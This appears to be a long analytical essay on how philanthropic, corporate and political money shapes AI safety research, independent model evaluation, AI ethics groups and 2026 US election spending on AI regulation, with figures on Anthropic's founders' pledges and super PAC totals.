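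Funders answered quickly in the comments. One grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against the pair or their institutions in any decision he made. Another reply said that whoever had predicted a backlash "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said the organization was interested in funding critiques of popular ideas in the movement, and another commenter offered to help critics find funding.

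One less sympathetic reader called the paper poorly argued and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". This reader thought it would be wrong to punish people for challenging the dominant view, but right to stop funding people who kept making bad arguments. Someone else objected that this would give funders far too much power over which ideas circulate. Funders have to judge quality, but they may struggle to tell a weak argument from one they dislike. A rejected critic would also have trouble knowing which was the reason for the rejection.

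The funders' public assurances have some value, because going back on them would look bad. However, Cremer's account suggests that the pressure came from colleagues who were trying to protect their institutes, though no funder had asked them to. A funder who sincerely welcomes criticism may therefore still hear little of it. The account comes from two authors describing people they don't name, so it can't show how common the fear was. Cremer wanted to break up the big funding bodies and reduce each organization's dependence on technology billionaires, which would make any one funder's displeasure less damaging.

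### Company money and the drug industry's record

Money from AI companies raises a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies sell the technology that the researchers study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first released in 2020, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI faculty at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the faculty whose funding they could determine, 58% had received grants, fellowships or similar support from large technology companies. The paper compares the technology industry's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's.

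This figure is not good evidence about AI safety donors because it counts money from companies, not philanthropists. It also measures how many professors had financial ties, not whether those ties changed their conclusions. A professor who once held a corporate fellowship is counted even if their later work criticizes the company.

Research on drugs offers better evidence of how funding can affect results. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies without industry sponsorship reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

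Standard measures of study quality did not explain the gap. The sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on most measures, and they did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). A company can still get a flattering result from a well-run trial, for example by comparing its drug with a weak competitor. Similarly, a careful reading of a single paper from an AI safety center might not reveal a funder's influence.

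But donor-funded AI research differs from drug trials in ways that suggest a smaller effect than the 34% figure. A drug company pays for a trial of its own product and earns more if the trial succeeds. Open Philanthropy sold nothing that a Berkeley paper could promote, although some AI safety donors hold stakes in AI companies. Drug companies also often design the trials and hold the data, whereas a center's donor usually pays for years of work on many subjects.

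Other differences between the fields could let a funder's expectations influence conclusions more in AI safety research than in drug research. Drug researchers broadly agree on how to run a trial, and they usually have to register it in advance. Much AI safety research has no such standards, and some of it consists of arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

### Whether centers contradict their funders

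"Democratising Risk" is an example of people at donor-funded centers attacking their funders' outlook, since its authors worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that Tallinn had supported. The trouble they describe suggests why there might be few other examples.

CSET's record is harder to interpret. In 2019 Open Philanthropy worried that AI regulation could be premature and that policymakers were too focused on technological superiority. In 2025 three CSET researchers argued in The Hill that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI, and the center held a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. Neither fits those worries well, but by then the funder's views had changed, and its leaders thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI. Google.org was one of CSET's largest donors that year, and a ban on state laws would have spared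 AI companies some regulation, so the article is better evidence of independence from Google. However, it was an opinion piece, not a research finding that a donor might have wanted to suppress.

To test a center's independence fairly, evaluators would have to list the results its donor would not want before reading its papers. These would include evidence that a danger the donor takes seriously is small, or that a program the donor paid for didn't work. Criticism of AI companies would not qualify, since AI safety donors often share it. Centers would also have to register their experiments in advance, so that outsiders could count those whose results were never published.

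Researchers could then compare donor-funded studies with others on the same question, using readers who didn't know who funded each one. Suppose 40 donor-funded studies and 40 others tested whether AI models hide their abilities from evaluators, and 30 of the donor-funded studies and 20 of the others found a serious problem. This gap would be larger than the one in drug research, but it would not prove that money had influenced the results. The donor might have picked teams with better tests, or teams that already expected to find a problem.

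Both groups could analyze the same models and data to narrow down the explanation for the gap. If the gap disappeared, it probably came from which experiments each group had chosen to run. If it remained, the groups were interpreting the same evidence differently, and the next step would be to check whether the donor-funded researchers already interpreted evidence that way before their first grant.

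## AI safety donors' financial stakes in AI companies

Some AI safety donors own shares in companies whose models their grantees test, which gives the donors a financial interest in the results. Most of the field's money has so far come from other sources, mainly Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. That may soon change, because Anthropic's founders have promised to give away shares worth more than ten times Coefficient's total giving to all causes.

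### From a grant to OpenAI to shares in Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended its grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares, but it gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

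The seat's effect is unclear. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky said it allowed Open Philanthropy to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time". A participant in another online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, recalled that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and was not trying to sell a seat for a grant. If so, the grant gave the donors little leverage because OpenAI didn't need the money badly enough. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined that year and voted in November 2023 to remove Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days.

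The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in early 2021, and AI safety donors were among their first investors. Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares the following year. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold those shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

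Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025, when he was already married to Daniela Amodei. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he led the development of the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient is its main funder, so readers should be a little careful with what it reports about Coefficient and its rivals.

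### The money that donors have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the pledges are not legally binding. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little in the early years. He still expects the founders to keep their word, as does the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of effective altruism.

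Employees also have a strong incentive to give. Olson reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations at three to one, and that about half of its staff take part in donation matching. An early employee who gave 1,000 shares could send 4,000 to charity. The company matches donations with non-voting stock, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

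On October 18, 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* committed 5% of the company's shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, a rise to $1.5 trillion could increase the fund from $50 billion to $105 billion. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the money stays under the company's control, unlike a gift to an outside charity. Anthropic cannot use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, though the company itself makes political donations. The announcement lists help for workers as one possible use and does not mention outside safety testing.

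Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after an offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at that day's close (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), but by November 28 its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

OpenAI's promised money is in the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of the company and appoints its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, while Ransohoff (2026) puts it at about $220 billion in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. The lower figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, and the higher one about $850 billion. Most of the money is in shares rather than cash. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* quotes the president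 of a foundation who called the OpenAI Foundation's early grants of $40.5 million "an embarrassingly small amount". The OpenAI Foundation has since planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. If it paid outsiders to test OpenAI's models, it would have an obvious conflict of interest, because it controls the company and gets its wealth from it.

Ransohoff's total of $370 billion combines the OpenAI Foundation's stake with the wealth that Anthropic's founders and employees intend for charity. If donors paid out 10% of it a year, they would give about $37 billion. She adds that this could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says that in earlier waves of new wealth, the wealthy gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to direct private fortunes to charity. At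 that rate, $370 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Her total is therefore a poor guide to how much charities will receive, though it is a reasonable estimate of how much donors may own.

### How the budget for scrutiny follows the share price

In March 2026 Transformer used a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven founders owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion. Each stake was therefore worth about $6.8 billion, and each founder's 80% pledge about $5.5 billion. Together the seven pledges came to about $38 billion, or about 10% of the company.

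Anthropic's October prospectus allowed a better calculation of the founders' stakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that the founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them. The benefit fund's 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, so there are about 16.9 billion shares in all. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4%, and the seven pledges cover 7.96% of the company.

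To illustrate what this could mean for AI safety, suppose the founders put the pledged shares into foundations that spend 5% of their grants on outside scrutiny of AI companies. None of the founders has announced such a plan. The last two columns use the prospectus figures and compare Ransohoff's 10% payout with a payout of 1.5%, which is closer to past practice.

| Value of Anthropic | Pledges if each founder owns 1.8% | Pledges using the prospectus | Yearly scrutiny budget at a 10% payout | Yearly scrutiny budget at a 1.5% payout |
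|---|---|---|---|---|
| $380 billion | $38 billion | $30 billion | $151 million | $23 million |
| $1 trillion | $101 billion | $80 billion | $398 million | $60 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $151 billion | $119 billion | $597 million | $90 million |

ABC News reports that the pledges are worth $112 billion at the offering price. This is slightly below the $119 billion in the table, probably because Anthropic issued new shares, which reduced the founders' percentage stakes.

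If Anthropic's value falls from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion, the scrutiny budget falls by a third, whether foundations pay out 1.5% or 10%. An evaluator could lose a third of its grant even if its work was excellent and every donor still wanted to support it. The payout rate matters even more, since foundations paying out 10% at the lowest valuation spend more than those paying out 1.5% at the highest.

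The example also shows why a donor might not welcome bad news. With the company valued at $1.5 trillion, a safety report that lowered the share price by 1% would reduce the founders' pledges by about $1.2 billion, more than half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026. The founders would also lose money on the 20% they plan to keep.

### Could the money bias findings?

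The first danger is that evaluators go easy on a company because its shareholders pay them. The Anthropic policy that Karnofsky worked on addresses this by requiring that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. But according to Transformer, Karnofsky has also written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A nonprofit that hopes for a large gift from these employees has a financial interest in Anthropic even if it owns no shares.

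METR has gone furthest to avoid this. Its *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The rule seems to have become stricter over time. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with on major risk decisions. It said that it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

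The rule still leaves METR with some ties to the companies. METR says that AI companies give it a large amount of free access to their models. If a company withdrew this access, METR's work would become harder and more expensive. METR also thanks Schmidt Sciences and donors who followed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for their support. Eric Schmidt and Tallinn, who supply much of the money behind these two funders, were early investors in Anthropic. The ban on employees' donations does not cover investors, though METR promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove in its reports on companies.

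Other groups have looser rules. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI (a research nonprofit) and MIRI had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. Without one, a reader of a favorable report can't easily find out which donations the group would refuse. The lack of a published policy doesn't show that these groups take such donations, or that a gift would change their conclusions.

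None of this is direct evidence of bias, and Transformer's critics do not identify any finding that changed because of a donor's shares. The Cochrane review of drug trials shows that such bias is possible, though a drug company has far more control over a trial than a shareholder has over METR. Researchers could look for bias by comparing how evaluators with and without Anthropic money treat different companies. Suppose evaluators with Anthropic money find serious problems in 20% of tests of Claude, Anthropic's model, and 40% of the same tests of an OpenAI model. If evaluators without Anthropic money find problems in 30% of tests of each, the first group is probably too lenient on Claude, too harsh on OpenAI's model, or both. A difference in general strictness would not explain this pattern, because a stricter evaluator would find more problems in both models.

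### Could critics go without money?

Donors who fund only people whose conclusions they can accept don't need to influence anyone's findings. Transformer quotes a forum user who expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer itself guesses that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable will receive little from the sale of Anthropic's shares, while groups that do alignment research or run tests for Anthropic's safety policy will be well funded.

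Donors with stakes in AI companies could favor work that doesn't slow those companies even if they never think about the share price. Karnofsky argues for work that helps companies reduce risks in ways "that don't slow them down". An Anthropic employee who agrees has a sincere reason to fund better tests rather than a campaign for a pause. Few people who think the company should not exist would have taken a job there, so its employees are unlikely to have the same range of opinions as AI safety researchers in general.

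Coefficient could make the problem worse. Smith calls it "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new wealth. If so, the field would gain money without gaining new people to judge proposals, and a project that Coefficient's staff disliked would have nowhere else to apply for money. Berger denies that his organization works for Anthropic. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* quotes him as saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

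The best evidence against this fear is that Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round and has a large stake in the company, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money, also made several small grants to PauseAI US, which wants to halt Anthropic's main business. But Tallinn doesn't work at Anthropic, and he had worried about AI for a decade before the company existed, so his behavior may not predict what its employees will do.

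Prominent people in AI safety have also publicly criticized Anthropic. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. They included Coxon, whose resignation had set off the alarm in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

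These attacks show that the prospect of Anthropic's money has not silenced the field. They are weaker evidence about groups that need a grant to survive, since Coxon and Adler already had reputations and access to the press. Most of the money also hasn't arrived yet. Its influence will be easier to judge in a few years, by checking whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies have grown as fast as groups that test models under the companies' voluntary rules.

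### Could the money disappear in a crash?

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of their valuations, like a financial contract whose value depends on a share price. If AI shares crash, there will be less money for this scrutiny at a time when it matters more.

The first part of this argument is sound for money that donors still hold as shares. The founders' pledges were worth about $140 billion at the closing price on November 19, but they are worth $80 billion at a company valuation of $1 trillion. That $60 billion difference built up in less than two weeks and is more than eight times everything Coefficient has given since it began.

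A fall in AI shares would still hurt charities less than the collapse of FTX did. Some of the Future Fund's grantees had to return their grants, but Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of Anthropic shares after a crash, because employees earned the shares legitimately. A charity that had already sold its shares would lose nothing. Anthropic's founders can also protect future gifts by selling shares before a fall. The prospectus lists all seven as sellers in the offering, though it leaves blank how many shares each planned to sell. Charities that hire staff on the basis of a pledge face more risk than those that wait for the money.

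Whether scrutiny matters more after a crash depends on what caused the crash. If AI stops improving and investors lose interest, the danger may shrink along with the budget. If the cause is higher interest rates or a cheaper rival taking Anthropic's customers, the models remain as dangerous as before. Companies short of cash might also cut their safety teams, leaving more work for outsiders.

A strict law could also cause Anthropic's shares to crash. If a donor who holds them funds a successful campaign to stop companies from training more powerful models, the shares would probably fall, and the donor would have less money for the next campaign. A donor who cares only about safety should accept that loss, but doing so would take unusual discipline when the shares are most of what the donor owns.

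### Tallinn's defense of investing in AI

Critics have asked Tallinn why he invests in a technology he thinks could kill everyone. In an online reply, he described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and said Moskovitz does something similar. He agreed that the criticism was fair under one way of thinking about such decisions, and said he was open to a better policy.

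He gave three reasons for carrying on. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have gone to ordinary venture capitalists without him. He gives away more when he is richer. And the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

The last reason is a good answer to TNW. For someone who fears rapid progress, AI shares work like insurance that pays out when progress speeds up. But the payout depends on progress making money for the companies, which is not quite the same as progress being dangerous. A serious accident could make AI look much more dangerous and wipe out the value of the shares.

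His first reason is probably right about the money, given how much Anthropic has raised since, but it is less convincing about his reputation. Tallinn thought investors known for caring about safety had plausibly helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure, and he said he had hesitated because he might seem to approve of the company. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest partly for that reason and partly to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favor. Tallinn's reply doesn't address the worry about bias. If his grants help researchers more than his investment helped Anthropic, the policy does good overall, but he is judging both effects while profiting from the investment.

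### Safeguards

Donors and grantees have several ways to limit these risks.

| Safeguard | Biased findings | Critics without money | A crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Helps readers judge a report | Little help | No help |
| Blind pool | Helps if grantees can't tell who paid | Helps if the managers are independent | Helps if the pool sells shares at once |
| Recusal | Helps with individual decisions | Helps a little | No help |
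| Public money | Helps, but adds political pressure | Helps if officials tolerate critics | Helps |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The 2017 page on the OpenAI grant disclosed the shared house and the engagement, so readers could decide how far to trust Open Philanthropy's reasoning. Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky also said he often opened meetings by mentioning his wife's job. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most such ties five months after the grant. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now acknowledges that many of the funder's staff have close ties to organizations that benefit from its grants, but it only summarizes general rules, so outsiders can't learn from it whether the person who investigated a particular grant owned shares in an AI company.

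A blind pool would separate donors from grantees. Donors would give shares to a fund, and its managers would sell them immediately, choose the grantees and keep secret which donor's money went where. Donors then couldn't reward grantees for favorable reports or punish them for critical ones. The secrecy would be less effective if nearly all of the money came from Anthropic's staff, because grantees could easily guess who was paying. Someone other than the donors would also have to choose the managers, or the pool could overlook the same problems that the donors do. And a pool could undermine a rule like METR's if the managers did not keep employees' money separate from everyone else's.

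Recusal means that people with a conflict of interest take no part in a decision. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. A funder could similarly keep staff who own Anthropic shares, or whose partner works there, away from grants to groups that test or oppose the company. This would be awkward in a field with only 30 to 60 grantmakers, many of whom know one another. Recusal also can't solve the problem when the donor owns the shares, because a donor who withdrew from every decision about AI would in effect have set up a blind pool.

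Anthropic uses a similar principle in its governance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees who can elect a majority of the board. It also describes a single share, with no economic value, that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Karnofsky once gave voting rights as one reason Daniela Amodei did not plan to sell all her shares. The founders can now sell or donate their ordinary shares and keep that 50.1% vote, so they have less reason to hold on to those shares. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts to charities, but still votes those shares, according to Lichtenberg.

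Public money is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend on rich donors. METR already receives some from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Government funding isn't tied to Anthropic's share price, though it can be cut if a president thinks the danger is a hoax. An evaluator that took a third of its money from governments, a third from a blind pool and a third from donors with no AI shares could lose any one source and still publish its next report.

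## Private money behind AI ethics groups and campaigns against regulation

Other sides of the AI debate also rely on rich people's money. Foundations built from industrial and technology fortunes support much of the best-known work on AI ethics, and a few investors and executives have financed the campaign against AI regulation.

### Who pays for AI ethics

Timnit Gebru, who criticized billionaires' influence on AI in her paper with Torres, started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after Google pushed her out in a dispute over a research paper. She wanted to study AI without depending on technology companies, so she turned to philanthropies funded by other private fortunes. DAIR's first $3.7 million came from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center (co-founded by the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor) and the Open Society Foundations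 (created by the billionaire investor George Soros). That was about a tenth of the grant Redwood received in November 2025.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, began with even closer ties to the industry. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017, when Crawford worked for Microsoft and Whittaker for Google, two of the companies they studied. Whittaker still helped organize a walkout by Google employees in 2018, and she left the company the next year.

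Pierre Omidyar is the AI ethics donor who most resembles Moskovitz. He made his fortune by founding eBay and gives partly through Omidyar Network, which combines a foundation with an LLC. In November 2023, Omidyar Network and nine other foundations jointly pledged more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. Omidyar Network has also funded work on strengthening labor and reforming capitalism. A technology fortune therefore doesn't always lead a donor to avoid such subjects, though one example can't establish what is typical.

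In October 2025, Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation led ten foundations in launching Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. Its subjects include democracy, education, work and culture, so some of the money will go to projects that few people would call AI ethics. The promise averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025, but it is large enough to show that AI ethics now has rich patrons.

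### Whether a dead donor is better than a living one

Someone who objects to Moskovitz's influence but not to the Ford Foundation's might say that Henry Ford is dead, his family lost control of the foundation long ago, and a board now runs it. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned from the board in 1976, complaining that the foundation didn't appreciate the capitalism that had paid for it, whereas a living donor with the same complaint could have cut the budget.

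The Ford Foundation had also sold the last of its Ford Motor shares by 1974, so it no longer had a financial stake in the company that made it rich. AI safety donors with large holdings in Anthropic still have such a stake. The foundations in Humanity AI probably own some AI shares through ordinary investment funds, but a fall in one company's value would affect them much less.

These advantages better protect a foundation against one person's whims and investments, but they don't give its board a democratic mandate. Trustees usually choose their own successors, and voters can't remove them or Moskovitz. Reich's complaint that a foundation can last forever applies more strongly to Ford than to a couple who plan to spend their fortune. A living donor can also admit a mistake and change course quickly, while a board may take years.

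### How charity, advocacy and election money differ

A US charity can publish research and do a limited amount of lobbying, but it can't support candidates. An advocacy nonprofit, often called a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, can lobby without limit and usually doesn't have to name its donors. It can also support candidates if that isn't its main activity, which usually means spending less than half its money on it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. A super PAC exists to influence elections. It can raise and spend unlimited sums, but it can't give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It has to name its donors, though one of them may be a nonprofit that doesn't name its own.

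People can also give directly to a candidate, up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Campaigns value this money more because they decide how to spend it, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

Gifts aimed more directly at elections get a smaller tax subsidy. A founder who gives shares to an advocacy nonprofit instead of a charity gets no deduction, but still avoids capital gains tax. This weakens Reich's objection to the subsidy when the money is political. His objection to unequal power is stronger in that case, because the donor is trying to choose the people who write the law.

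### The campaign against regulation

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists its largest donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

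The super PAC Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give $50 million, and told The New York Times in February 2026 that the second half would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it never did. OpenAI employees had criticized the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction" and had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gives employees most of the credit for the reversal, and Curi also describes an internal revolt as part of the reason.

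This illustrates the informal pressure that Reich's critics say can restrain donors. Brockman faced no election, but he needed the cooperation of researchers who could easily find other jobs. The pressure worked because he was also the employees' boss. Moskovitz's grantees have much less power over him, since they need his money more than he needs any one of them.

Leading the Future also spent far less than it had planned. In February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the network planned to spend $125 million that year. By April, the network claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) reports that all the super PACs on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on candidates by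 November 6. Even if all of that came from Leading the Future, it was less than a quarter of the planned sum.

The network still had just over $20 million after the election. The rest is harder to trace, because totals for money raised can include promises such as Brockman's, and affiliated nonprofits can spend on advertising that doesn't count as support for a candidate. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

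Other money is even harder to trace. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California and, with Google, another focused on California's legislature. Totals for congressional races exclude this money. Taylor Budowich, the former White House official who circulated Dario Amodei's old blog post, runs Innovation Council Action, an advocacy nonprofit that planned to spend $100 million and doesn't disclose its donors.

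That secrecy is relevant to Sacks's charge that billionaires secretly built a movement against AI. Weiss-Blatt could trace the money behind AI safety largely because Coefficient and other philanthropists publish most of their grants, but nobody can do the same for Innovation Council Action.

### The campaign for regulation

Supporters of regulation also had rich backers. In October 2026 Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that year's races, including direct gifts by researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. One donor was Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community. He told her he got involved because politicians might stay silent if a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" threatened them. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, launched a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million on one candidate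 in New York.

Anthropic has given the most to this side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit tied to three super PACs, and it gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election. Reporters widely assumed that the first gift would help elect candidates, as Bloomberg Law's headline shows. Anthropic corrected them only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

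The restriction is less strict than it sounds. Public First Action ran an advertisement praising Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. An advertisement like that may help a politician without counting as election spending. Anthropic's money can also free other donations for use in elections. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education and lobbying, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and still keep its political share below half. Nothing suggests that it spent that much.

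Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of this, and other donors gave the remaining three-quarters. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

Guardrails Alliance depends less on the very rich. It launched in June as a $5 million super PAC backed by technology workers and unions (Constantin, *Guardrails Alliance*, 2026). By October, the super PAC and a related nonprofit had raised $11.7 million. A group of OpenAI employees promised more than $200,000 of their own money. Gage classes Guardrails as populist rather than part of AI safety, because its supporters think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Curi's $48 million therefore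 includes some money from people who share the left's complaint about AI safety.

| Kind of money | Donor or group | Sum | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | DAIR's first donors | $3.7 million | Start-up grants, 2021 |
| Charity | Humanity AI | $500 million | Promised over five years from 2025 |
| Charity | Coefficient, AI safety | $519 million | Committed in 2024 and 2025 |
| Advocacy | Anthropic to Public First Action | $40 million | Given in 2026, barred from elections |
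| Mostly advocacy | Innovation Council Action | $100 million | Planned spending |
| Advocacy and elections | Public First Action | $80 million | Raised by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic |
| Advocacy and elections | Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million | Raised by April 2026, by the network's own account |
| Advocacy and elections | Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million | Raised by October 2026 |
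| Elections | Industry-side super PACs | $27.9 million | Spent by November 6, 2026, according to Gage |
| Elections | Safety and populist super PACs | $44.4 million | Spent by November 6, 2026, according to Gage |
| Elections | Safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | Spent by mid-October 2026, according to Curi |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The last two count many of the same advertisements, but Curi also includes gifts to campaigns, while Gage covers only super PACs. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs by election day, compared with Gage's $72.3 million, probably because the trackers classify some committees differently. Final reports were not due until December 3, so all these totals may change a little. None of them includes AI companies' ordinary lobbying budgets.

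The outlets that tallied this spending also have philanthropic backers. Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient. Omidyar funded the launch of The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis. The tracker and the analysis both relied on public election filings, so readers who distrust either donor can check the numbers.

### What the election money bought

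More than a quarter of AI super PACs' spending went to one congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's main AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future, backed by industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, backed by AI safety donors, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's donors didn't get an opponent of regulation.

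The general election went worse for Leading the Future, which lost all three competitive races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina on which it spent $4.8 million. The Democrats Public First supported won and most of the Republicans it supported lost, so the Democrats' strong year probably affected the results more than the money did. The same caution applies to Gage's figure that all 11 candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and another populist group, Tomorrow Together, were defeated. That figure counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him, and nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

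These results count against the idea that a few rich donors can simply buy AI policy. OpenAI's Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But donors can influence politicians without changing who wins. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. White argues that industry super PACs spend on safe seats to buy or reward loyalty, which would help them in later votes on AI laws. Eliosoff feared that candidates would instead avoid the subject so as not to be targeted as Bores was. Neither effect would appear in election results. A researcher could test for both by comparing how legislators who did and didn't receive this help vote on the same AI bill, after accounting for what they had said about AI before the spending.

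### The reply that everyone is funded by someone

Defenders of AI safety can fairly reply that their critics have rich donors too. Anyone who dismisses a safety researcher for taking Moskovitz's money, but trusts an ethics researcher who takes Omidyar's, needs a reason other than the donor's wealth. David Sacks also needs one if he objects to billionaires who fund warnings about AI but not to those who fund Leading the Future.

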